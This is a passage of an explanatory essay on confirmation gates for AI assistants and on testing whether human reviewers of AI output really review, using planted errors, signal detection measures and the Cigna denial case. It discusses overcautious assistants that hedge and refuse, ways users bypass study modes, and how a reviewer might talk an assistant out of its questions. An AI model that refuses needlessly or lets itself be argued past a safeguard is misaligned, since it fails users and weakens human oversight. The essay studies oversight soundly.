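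When people wrote without AI, they scored higher on ownership and recall (0.88) and finished faster on average than with any of the six designs. For a short paragraph on a familiar subject, the obstacles therefore removed the time saving that makes a chatbot attractive. A harder task might give a different result, because people would need the help more.

Participants reacted differently to the same design. One found Elenchus's questions helpful for critical thinking, but another had already settled on an argument and wanted evidence for it, so more questions got in the way. With Less is More, people sent an average of six prompts instead of two, and some built their paragraph from a thesis, a claim and an example. A participant who used Timer Lockout gave up on the chatbot's text and "just wrote it myself".

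Others tried to get around the minimum length. Think Multiplier was supposed to reject padding, but one participant still reached the required word count by adding long strings of single letters, and another pasted the chatbot's earlier replies into new prompts. A minimum length therefore fails condition (b) of the two-part test.

The study doesn't show whether any of the designs helps people catch errors. Chen and Gero measured involvement, and someone can remember a paragraph well and feel that it is their own even when its main claim is false. The ranking of the six designs is also uncertain because the study had only 24 participants.

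### Study modes come with an off switch

Several companies already sell assistants that can hold back an answer. OpenAI added study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025. According to *Introducing study mode* (2025), it uses guiding questions, hints and quizzes instead of giving answers, and users can switch it on and off during a conversation. OpenAI built it by giving the model written instructions, and accepted that this would cause some inconsistent behaviour. The help page *Using study mode in ChatGPT* still warns that the mode may sometimes give a direct answer.

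Leaving study mode on the ChatGPT website takes about as much thought as clicking "OK". The user puts the cursor next to the word "Study" in the message box and presses Backspace.

Google's Gemini has a similar mode called Guided Learning. Users start it by clicking a button, according to Google's *Use learning tools in Gemini Apps*, and Engadget's *Gemini's new Guided Learning mode can quiz students* describes it as a toggle in the prompt box. Anthropic's Claude had a Learning option that users could turn off at any time, according to Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs*. Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills* says that Learning is now a "skill", an add-on that users must install and then activate in a conversation. By default, all three modes affect only people who choose them.

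Administrators of some university and school workspaces can require ChatGPT's study mode, and students then have no option to turn it off. But the requirement doesn't cover Projects, which group related chats, or GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT, so a student can bypass the gate by opening either one.

Parents can make a teenager's new chats start in study mode, with the same two exceptions. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* adds that the teenager can unlink the two accounts at any time, which ends the parent's control. ChatGPT then notifies the parent, so a teenager who expects to have to explain unlinking the accounts may decide not to do it.

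### What developers ask of their assistants

AI companies also publish guidelines for how their models should behave, and these affect whether an assistant asks a question and whether it insists on an answer. In the October 2025 version of its guidelines, the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) says that an assistant can limit the harm from its mistakes by controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. The question about the 172 missing photos informs the user well, unlike "Are you sure?", which gives no information.

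The Model Spec also tells the model to follow instructions from users and developers except in specific categories, such as requests for help with violence. If a user says "stop asking and just tell me", an assistant that follows this rule will usually have to answer, unless the product's developer has instructed it otherwise.

In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks Claude to treat users as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them". It rejects help that hedges everything and refuses whenever there is doubt. It also worries that a model trained to always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even when this doesn't serve the person, could come to care more about covering itself than about the person's needs. A rule to ask "Are you sure?" before every task would carry the same risk.

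But Anthropic also thinks that clear rules make sense when errors are so serious that people need to be able to predict what the model will do. That supports requiring the assistant to always ask before it deletes data or sends money, and letting it judge when to question an essay plan.

### When is the question paternalistic?

Someone who asks for an answer has already decided what kind of help they want. Replying with a question takes up their time and may imply that they haven't thought. When asked to design their own chatbot, many of Chen and Gero's participants described one that could switch between reflective questions and direct answers, or let them turn the obstacles on and off.

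A user who dislikes the questions can also open another chatbot within seconds, and may pick one that agrees with everything. A gate that withholds only an answer therefore nearly always fails condition (a), because other assistants can give the same answer.

An optional gate may also miss the people who need it most. *The Decision to Verify* found that whether people checked a chatbot's answer depended mainly on views they already held, such as how much they trusted chatbots. Some people checked whatever the context, while others trusted the chatbot by default. Those who already check seem more likely to turn the gate on.

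These objections are strong when the user alone bears the consequences and the assistant has nothing new to tell them. An adult who wants a recipe, or even a finished essay, can reasonably object to being questioned first. The objections are weaker when other people bear the consequences. Paternalism means restricting someone for their own good, but a question asked before an email goes to 400 customers protects the customers. A question can also give the user information they would want. The woman with the photos can still delete all of them, but now she knows that 172 have no copy.

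### Gates that can hold

A gate that the user has chosen isn't paternalistic in the same way. A student can decide on Sunday that she wants hints instead of answers all week. But on Thursday night, when she is tired and the essay is due, she can reverse that decision with one press of Backspace. She would be more likely to stick to it if switching off the hints-only mode took effect the next morning, or if she had asked a friend to control the setting. She could still use another chatbot, but that would mean breaking her own rule.

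A gate can also work if it guards an action that only the assistant can carry out. Another chatbot can tell the woman how to delete her photos, but it can't delete them without access to her account. She could still bypass the question by deleting them by hand, so the gate's strength depends on how inconvenient that is. The insurer's gate can be stronger. If only the assistant can release payments, the reviewer has to answer the question before releasing one, even if she consults another chatbot first.

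For this to work, the block has to be in the payment software. If the assistant's instructions are the only barrier, the reviewer may be able to talk the assistant out of asking. ChatGPT's parental controls use the safer arrangement. A parent can ask ChatGPT in a conversation to change a setting, but the change takes effect only after the parent reviews it and selects "Allow". Teenagers can ask about their settings but can't change the ones a parent manages, even if they persuade ChatGPT that they should be allowed to.

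People can still click "Allow" without reading what they're approving. A question with an answer that software can check, such as the total on the misread repair bill, would make a stronger gate. The insurer's reviewer could have another chatbot read the bill, so the question doesn't guarantee that she looks at it herself, but a second reading may still catch the error.

### Long conversations remain untested

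Participants in Chen and Gero's study wrote short paragraphs with an average of two to six prompts each. Chen and Gero call for tests on longer tasks, where people's needs change as they work, and for studies of when people turn optional obstacles on and off over days or weeks.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that most evidence for cognitive forcing comes from single decisions. In their own test with longer chats, cognitive forcing had no clear benefit. They asked participants to flag manipulative messages, but 80% flagged none. Participants flagged only 4% of the flattering messages and followed 77% of the recommendations that came with them. An assistant therefore can't rely on users to report when something seems wrong, and should ask about a particular fact instead.

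Neither study followed people for months as they answered a new, case-specific question before every risky action, so it is unclear whether users would learn stock replies to such questions too. The woman with the photos could get used to answering "copy them first" without reading, which would do little harm. "Delete them too" would be a much worse habit, so the assistant shouldn't make that the easiest reply.

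## Test the gate and show that the review is real

Every gate produces a record of approvals, whether or not anyone thought about them. To test whether its reviewers are thinking, an organisation can mix cases with known wrong recommendations in with the real ones and count how many of the wrong recommendations the reviewers reject. Anthropic used this method on its 1,053 testers.

### Plant errors that can't do harm

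Suppose the insurer has ten reviewers and wants to know whether the answer-first gate works better than the tick box on the claims its filter picks out. It could run the test like this:

1. Collect past claims on which the AI system was wrong and somebody found out later, for example through an appeal. Add some on which it was right. Change the names, dates and amounts so that nobody recognises them.
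2. Mark these claims in the payment software, where reviewers can't see the mark, and make the software refuse to pay them or send letters about them. Approve a few beforehand to check that it does refuse.
3. Give the new gate to five reviewers chosen at random, and leave the other five with the old one.
4. Add about one planted error a day to each reviewer's queue, and planted correct claims at the same rate.
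5. Record each verdict and how long it took, and withdraw the claim as soon as the reviewer has decided.
6. Compare the two groups' catch rates, false rejection rates and times.

The second step has to cover people as well as software. A reviewer with doubts may phone the plumber named in the report, so the plumber's number should reach someone who knows about the test.

The insurer should tell its reviewers that it plants claims, but not which ones. Knowing this may make them more careful, which would distort a one-off test. But if the insurer keeps planting claims, the extra care becomes part of how the gate works. The insurer should withhold the results from reviewers until the comparison is over, because feedback would train both groups.

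Without the control group, the insurer couldn't tell what the new gate added. A 50% catch rate is no improvement if reviewers with the tick box also catch 50%. If the new gate does better but takes longer, the insurer still won't know whether the improvement came from the questions or just the extra time. A third group with the old gate and a matching delay, like the time-matched group in Su and colleagues' essay experiment, would help separate the two.

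When a gate appears only in some cases, the insurer also needs to know when it would have appeared for the control group. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which the software logged each alert for doctors in the control group without displaying it.

### Why the catch rate isn't enough

A gate can raise the catch rate just by making people reject more AI outputs. Signal detection theory separates this effect from better judgement. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI.

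In this theory, every recommendation raises some doubt in the reviewer, and she rejects it when her doubt passes a threshold. Wrong recommendations raise more doubt on average than correct ones, but some correct ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine. If she lowers the threshold, she catches more errors but also rejects more correct recommendations. To catch more errors without more false rejections, she has to get better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones.

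Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain that the hit rate (here, the catch rate) mixes these two things up, and so does the overall share of correct answers. A measure called d′ ("d-prime") isolates the ability to tell the kinds apart:

d′ = *Z*(catch rate) − *Z*(false rejection rate)

*Z* turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 at 50%, positive above that and negative below. Spreadsheets have a function for it. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer can't tell wrong recommendations from correct ones at all.

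In the running example, the reviewer catches 60% of errors and rejects 5% of correct recommendations. *Z*(60%) is 0.253 and *Z*(5%) is −1.645, so her d′ is 0.253 + 1.645, or about 1.90.

Now suppose that a new gate raises her catch rate to 90% and her false rejection rate to 30%. Her d′ is then 1.282 + 0.524, or about 1.81. She catches half as many errors again as before, yet she is no better at telling good recommendations from bad. Her threshold has moved. A second measure, *c*, captures this:

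*c* = −½ × [*Z*(catch rate) + *Z*(false rejection rate)]

A positive *c* means that she leans towards approving and a negative one that she leans towards rejecting. Hers went from 0.70 to −0.38.

The new gate may still be worth having. On the 20 claims a day that the filter selects, she would catch 1.8 more errors, worth $1,800, and reject 3.5 more correct recommendations, which costs $700. But the insurer could probably have got much of this benefit by telling her to reject when in doubt. Stanislaw and Todorov cite a study in which instructions about "reasonable doubt" changed how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they told guilty defendants from innocent ones. And if a false rejection cost as much as a missed error, the same gate would cost more than it saved.

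*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports a shift of this kind in an experiment with 290 people. Participants looked at 16 words and judged whether they contained a given theme. Some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, some had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendations, and some had no AI. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say the theme was present, while those who only explored the evidence had about the same threshold as people without AI. Participants who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their knowledge didn't affect where they set their threshold.

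Benk and Miller call this shift a "hidden bias" because a test of accuracy alone would have missed it. The shift may not have been harmful, since people without AI leaned heavily towards saying the theme was absent and the recommendations moved them closer to neutral. Each person also made only 20 judgements, half of them in training.

Designers who compare studies should check how each one defines a hit and a false alarm. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit means accepting correct advice and a false alarm means accepting incorrect advice. If a hit instead means rejecting incorrect advice and a false alarm means rejecting correct advice, d′ stays the same but the sign of *c* reverses. The paper also counts only cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI, so its rates aren't directly comparable with the insurer's.

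The measure assumes that doubt follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of claim. The insurer can't check this from approvals and rejections alone and would need reviewers to rate how sure they are. The formula also fails when either rate is 0% or 100%, which is common in a small test. A standard fix is to add half a case to each of the four counts (errors caught, errors missed, correct recommendations rejected and correct ones approved) before calculating the rates.

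### How many errors to plant

The number of planted errors depends on how large a difference the insurer wants to detect. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two catch rates and *p̄* is their average, each group needs about

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits false positives. If the gates were equally good, only 5% of such tests would find a difference in either direction. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it would detect a real difference of the chosen size four times out of five.

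| Catch rates to tell apart | Independent planted errors in each group |
|---|---|
| 15% and 50% | 27 |
| 60% and 75% | 152 |
| 60% and 63% | about 4,100 |

A small test is therefore enough to tell a gate that people click through from one that makes about half of them stop, but it can't confirm small improvements. With five reviewers in each group, each given one planted error a day, it would take more than three years to confirm the rise from 60% to 63% at which the answer-first gate would pay for itself, so the insurer will have to decide without that proof. The insurer also shouldn't take "no significant difference" in a small test to mean that the gate does nothing. If reviewers catch 14 of 27 planted errors, for example, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 69%.

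The results also have to be independent, and they aren't if a few reviewers each see many planted errors. One careless reviewer could miss six in a row, which would mostly be evidence about her. The usual correction multiplies *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of planted errors per reviewer and *r* is the correlation between one reviewer's results. With five reviewers in each group and an *r* of 0.1, the insurer would need about 53 planted errors per group instead of 27, or nearly 11 per reviewer. Anthropic avoided this problem by planting only one command per tester.

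Measuring false rejections takes more cases but less preparation. Each group has to judge about 435 correct recommendations to detect a rise in the false rejection rate from 5% to 10%. Five reviewers together see 70 correct recommendations a day in the real claims that pass through the gate, so a week or two would be enough. A specialist would then re-examine every claim where a reviewer rejected the recommendation, and a sample of those where the reviewer approved it, to see which recommendations had been correct.

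### What airports have learned

Airport security has the best-established use of planted errors. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real bag, usually for 1 to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately tells her whether the threat was fictional. If it was, she has to inspect the bag again without it. The projected threats make targets less rare, which should help screeners notice real ones, and they also provide a score for each screener. EU rules require extra training for screeners whose score is too low.

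In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues tested whether screeners who score well on projected threats also find more real ones. They analysed about 1.2 million projected threats, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport between 2015 and 2019, and compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Each standard deviation increase in a screener's score was associated with almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item. This is good evidence that planted errors can measure the ability to catch real ones, at least at this airport.

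Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower share than of the projected ones, so the projected scores were too high. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who scores 90% shouldn't be expected to find 90% of real threats. The insurer should likewise use planted errors mainly to compare gates or periods, and assume that the catch rate is probably higher than it would be for real errors.

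A single person's score also takes a long time to become dependable. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners. They consider 0.7 enough for comparing groups, and reaching it took about 100 projected threats per screener. For decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took between 159 and 324 threats. More were needed in later years, when most screeners found nearly everything and their scores hardly differed.

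Claims reviewers may differ from one another more or less than screeners do, so these numbers are only a rough guide. But at one planted error a day, reaching 100 would take about five months. The insurer could judge its gate within weeks, long before it could fairly judge any one reviewer by her score.

Projected threats don't always look real. A bomb may seem to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) put the share of artificial-looking images at about one in six. They had 83 screeners search 600 images from an airport, and found that poorly aligned threats were easier to spot. The overall effect was small. They estimate that the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% without these flaws, instead of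 11.7%.

Screeners may also come to recognise the pictures. Scores rose over the four years at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, but the researchers couldn't tell whether screeners had become better at finding threats or more familiar with the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large stock of images that represents what screeners have to find. If the insurer planted the same six slow leaks every month, its reviewers would soon recognise them.

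The most serious gap is the missing false alarm rate. The airport's system counted how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, but many of those bags did contain too much liquid or a laptop that should have been in a separate tray. Buser and colleagues couldn't work out d′, so a screener who was suspicious of everything would have scored well. Some systems for checked baggage insert a complete stored image of a bag instead of adding a threat to a real one, which lets airports inspect the images in advance and include harmless bags. The insurer's test likewise plants whole claims, some of which deserve approval.

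Feedback can also mislead. When the system reports that a suspicious bag contains no fictional threat, a screener may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. A reviewer who rejects a claim and learns that it wasn't a test could make the same mistake, so the message should remind her that a real customer is waiting and that she still needs to resolve her doubt.

### What ordinary records can show

Most organisations already have records from their gates and would rather use them than plant errors. Those records can reveal some bad reviews, but they can't prove that a review was good.

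| Record | Useful for finding | Can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Sudden changes, or a reviewer far out of line with colleagues who see similar cases | Whether she approved the right cases |
| Time on screen | Decisions too quick for anyone to have read the file | Whether a slow reviewer was reading |
| Length of written reasons | Copied text, if many reasons are identical | Who wrote the reason, or whether it came before the decision |
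| Override rate | Warnings that people nearly always dismiss | Whether they were right to dismiss them |

Time is the most useful of these because it can show that a review was too short to be real. Nobody can compare a plumber's report with a policy in three seconds. But longer isn't always better. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per judgement and people who saw only a recommendation took 28.9 seconds, but the slower group was not significantly more accurate.

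Samal and colleagues' study shows how misleading an override rate can be. Their alert appeared when a doctor in one of 15 primary-care clinics opened the record of a patient with chronic kidney disease and uncontrolled high blood pressure. It recommended a drug and a blood test. The doctor had to accept the recommendations, postpone the alert to the next visit, or override it and give a reason. They call this a hard stop, although doctors could get past it on their own with a few clicks.

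Doctors overrode 59.6% of the 1,243 alerts and postponed another 14.6%, but these high rates don't necessarily mean that the alert failed. In nearly nine out of ten overrides, the doctor said she would repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or discuss the drug with the patient, which are all sensible things to do before prescribing. The alert appeared so early in the visit that one doctor complained of not having met the patient yet.

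The trial's main results suggest that many doctors dismissed the alert and then acted on it later in the visit. Doctors placed orders in line with the recommendations for 49.9% of patients in the alert group and 34.6% in the control group, and blood pressure fell significantly more in the alert group. Anyone who looked only at the override rate might have switched off an alert that was working.

A plausible reason doesn't prove that the doctor thought about the decision, since she could have picked "will repeat the blood pressure measurement" just to close the box. Postponing required no reason, and Samal and colleagues suspect that some doctors used it to bypass the box. Acceptance doesn't prove much either, since Samal and colleagues found four orders that doctors seemed to have signed by mistake. One was for a drug that the patient had never taken and later noticed on her list.

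### Test again once the gate is routine

A test in the first week measures how people respond to the gate while it is still new. In Vance and colleagues' experiment, students refused far fewer risky apps after three weeks of identical warnings. The insurer should repeat the test after about six weeks, and then every few months. It would need about 35 independent planted errors in each period to detect a fall in the catch rate from 63% to 30%.

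The insurer should measure both rates again, because the remedy depends on which one has changed. Stanislaw and Todorov note that factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on, usually because their threshold changes rather than because they lose ability. If the insurer's reviewers catch fewer errors and also make fewer false rejections, with the same d′, they have probably become readier to approve. Feedback on planted errors, or a filter that sends them fewer sound claims, may help. If d′ has fallen, they have become worse at telling faulty claims from sound ones, and the insurer should look at the evidence on the screen, the questions and the workload.

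The AI system changes too. A new version may read repair bills perfectly but misunderstand exclusions in new ways. Planted errors from the old version would then test reviewers on mistakes that no longer happen, so the insurer should refresh its set of planted errors after each update.

Permanent planting adds one five-minute claim a day, which costs $10 per reviewer. Each percentage point of the catch rate is worth $60 a day, so planting covers the cost of the reviewer's time if it keeps that rate even a fifth of a point higher than it would otherwise be. Preparing the claims costs extra.

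### What European law asks for

Two EU laws give organisations another reason to check whether their reviews are real. Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to keep in mind that people may come to trust the output by reflex or more than it deserves, which the Act calls automation bias. All of these requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

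Awareness of automation bias is an easy requirement to meet, because a training slide could make reviewers aware of it without helping them catch more errors. Article 14 also says that people must be able to oversee the system effectively, but it doesn't set a catch rate or prescribe a test. A company that has measured both rates against a control would have much better evidence of effective oversight than one that has only kept signatures.

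The high-risk rules don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. The National Law Review reports that the new date for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, is 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry. A bank that uses AI to assess loan applicants will therefore have to comply from December 2027. The insurer's system for water-damage claims probably isn't high-risk, because in insurance that category covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies.

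The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, and Article 22 is directly relevant to gates. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

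A company can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee click "approve", according to guidelines on automated decision-making from the EU's data protection authorities, which the European Data Protection Board endorsed in 2018. Human involvement has to be meaningful, not a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If she routinely applies the system's output without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

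These conditions are much easier to check with a test than with a policy document. Rejecting a planted claim shows whether a rejection takes effect. Reviewing past cases without time pressure shows whether the reviewer has the competence and data. The catch rate shows whether she influences the result when the system is wrong, which is when her influence matters.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, similarly warns that adding a human to a decision process doesn't in itself ensure better outcomes. The EDPS adds that organisations shouldn't use that person to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

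### 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how Cigna, a large US health insurer, reviewed claims. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. According to internal documents and former employees, Cigna's software checked whether each patient's test or procedure was on the list the company accepted for that diagnosis. If it wasn't, the claim went to a doctor for denial, and doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took ten seconds.

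The documents show that over two months in 2022, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The total was about 100 hours, while five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months.

One of the patients, himself a doctor, received a bill for a $350 vitamin D test that Cigna had called medically unnecessary, although the test had confirmed a deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid. In one document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal.

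Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system, known as PXDX, to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was wrong to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't deny anyone care. The company didn't answer detailed questions about the figures.

Patients sued in California in July 2023. Their complaint alleges that PXDX is an "improper scheme" to deny payments automatically, as quoted in Crooks and Liars (2023), a partisan political blog.

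If the reporting is accurate, Cigna's gate badly failed condition (b) of the two-part test, since one click dealt with 50 cases. Planted errors aren't needed to show this, because 1.2 seconds is too short to read a medical record. The signatures alone wouldn't have revealed the failure, because every patient's letter had a doctor's name on it.

The former Cigna executive who built the system defended it by arguing that reviewing a small claim by hand can cost more than paying it, and that everyone gains when insurers stop paying for unneeded care. He may be right that a five-minute review of every $350 test isn't worthwhile. That would be a reason to let software decide these claims openly and to check how often its list is wrong, but it doesn't justify presenting the result as a doctor's judgement.

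### Can oversight rules make matters worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that people mostly can't do what oversight policies expect of them, because they miss the algorithm's errors and often override it when it is right. He argues that the policies therefore give a false sense of security. They make it acceptable to use flawed algorithms that would otherwise face more resistance, and they shift the blame from the officials and companies who chose the algorithm to the employee who was supposed to catch its mistakes.

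Anthropic's experiment fits Green's first claim, and the Cigna case fits the second, although it involves a private company. A law required a doctor to review denials, but doctors seem to have merely signed them. Patients may well have been more willing to accept a denial from a doctor than one from a list.

The law could require evidence that human review works. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, called for randomised trials of human oversight as part of the checks that high-risk systems must pass. It argued that nobody should use a system in its current form if the trials showed that people couldn't prevent its biases. It cited an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard an algorithm's poor advice, even after several rounds with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Article 14 of the Act as adopted doesn't require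 such trials.

This reply partly concedes Green's point. He too wants to move the burden of proof to the institution, which would have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that people can oversee it. The public would then have a say. He would not accept a good catch rate as enough, and there are reasons to agree with him. A test can include only mistakes that somebody has recognised. If the insurer's system undervalued claims from poorer districts and its auditors considered those valuations correct, no planted claim would expose the problem, and reviewers might pass every test while the system kept treating people unfairly.

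An organisation that tests its own gate can make the test easy. It can plant obvious errors, stop when the numbers look good, or publish the catch rate but not the false rejections. Someone outside the claims department should choose the planted errors, and the insurer should set the pass mark and the number of errors before the test starts. The insurer might require reviewers to catch at least half of the planted errors while rejecting no more than 10% of correct recommendations.

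It also has to decide in advance what happens if the gate fails. Until it repairs the gate, the honest course would be to tell customers that software decides their claims. Customers in the EU could then invoke Article 22, and many would be entitled to ask for a person to review their case.
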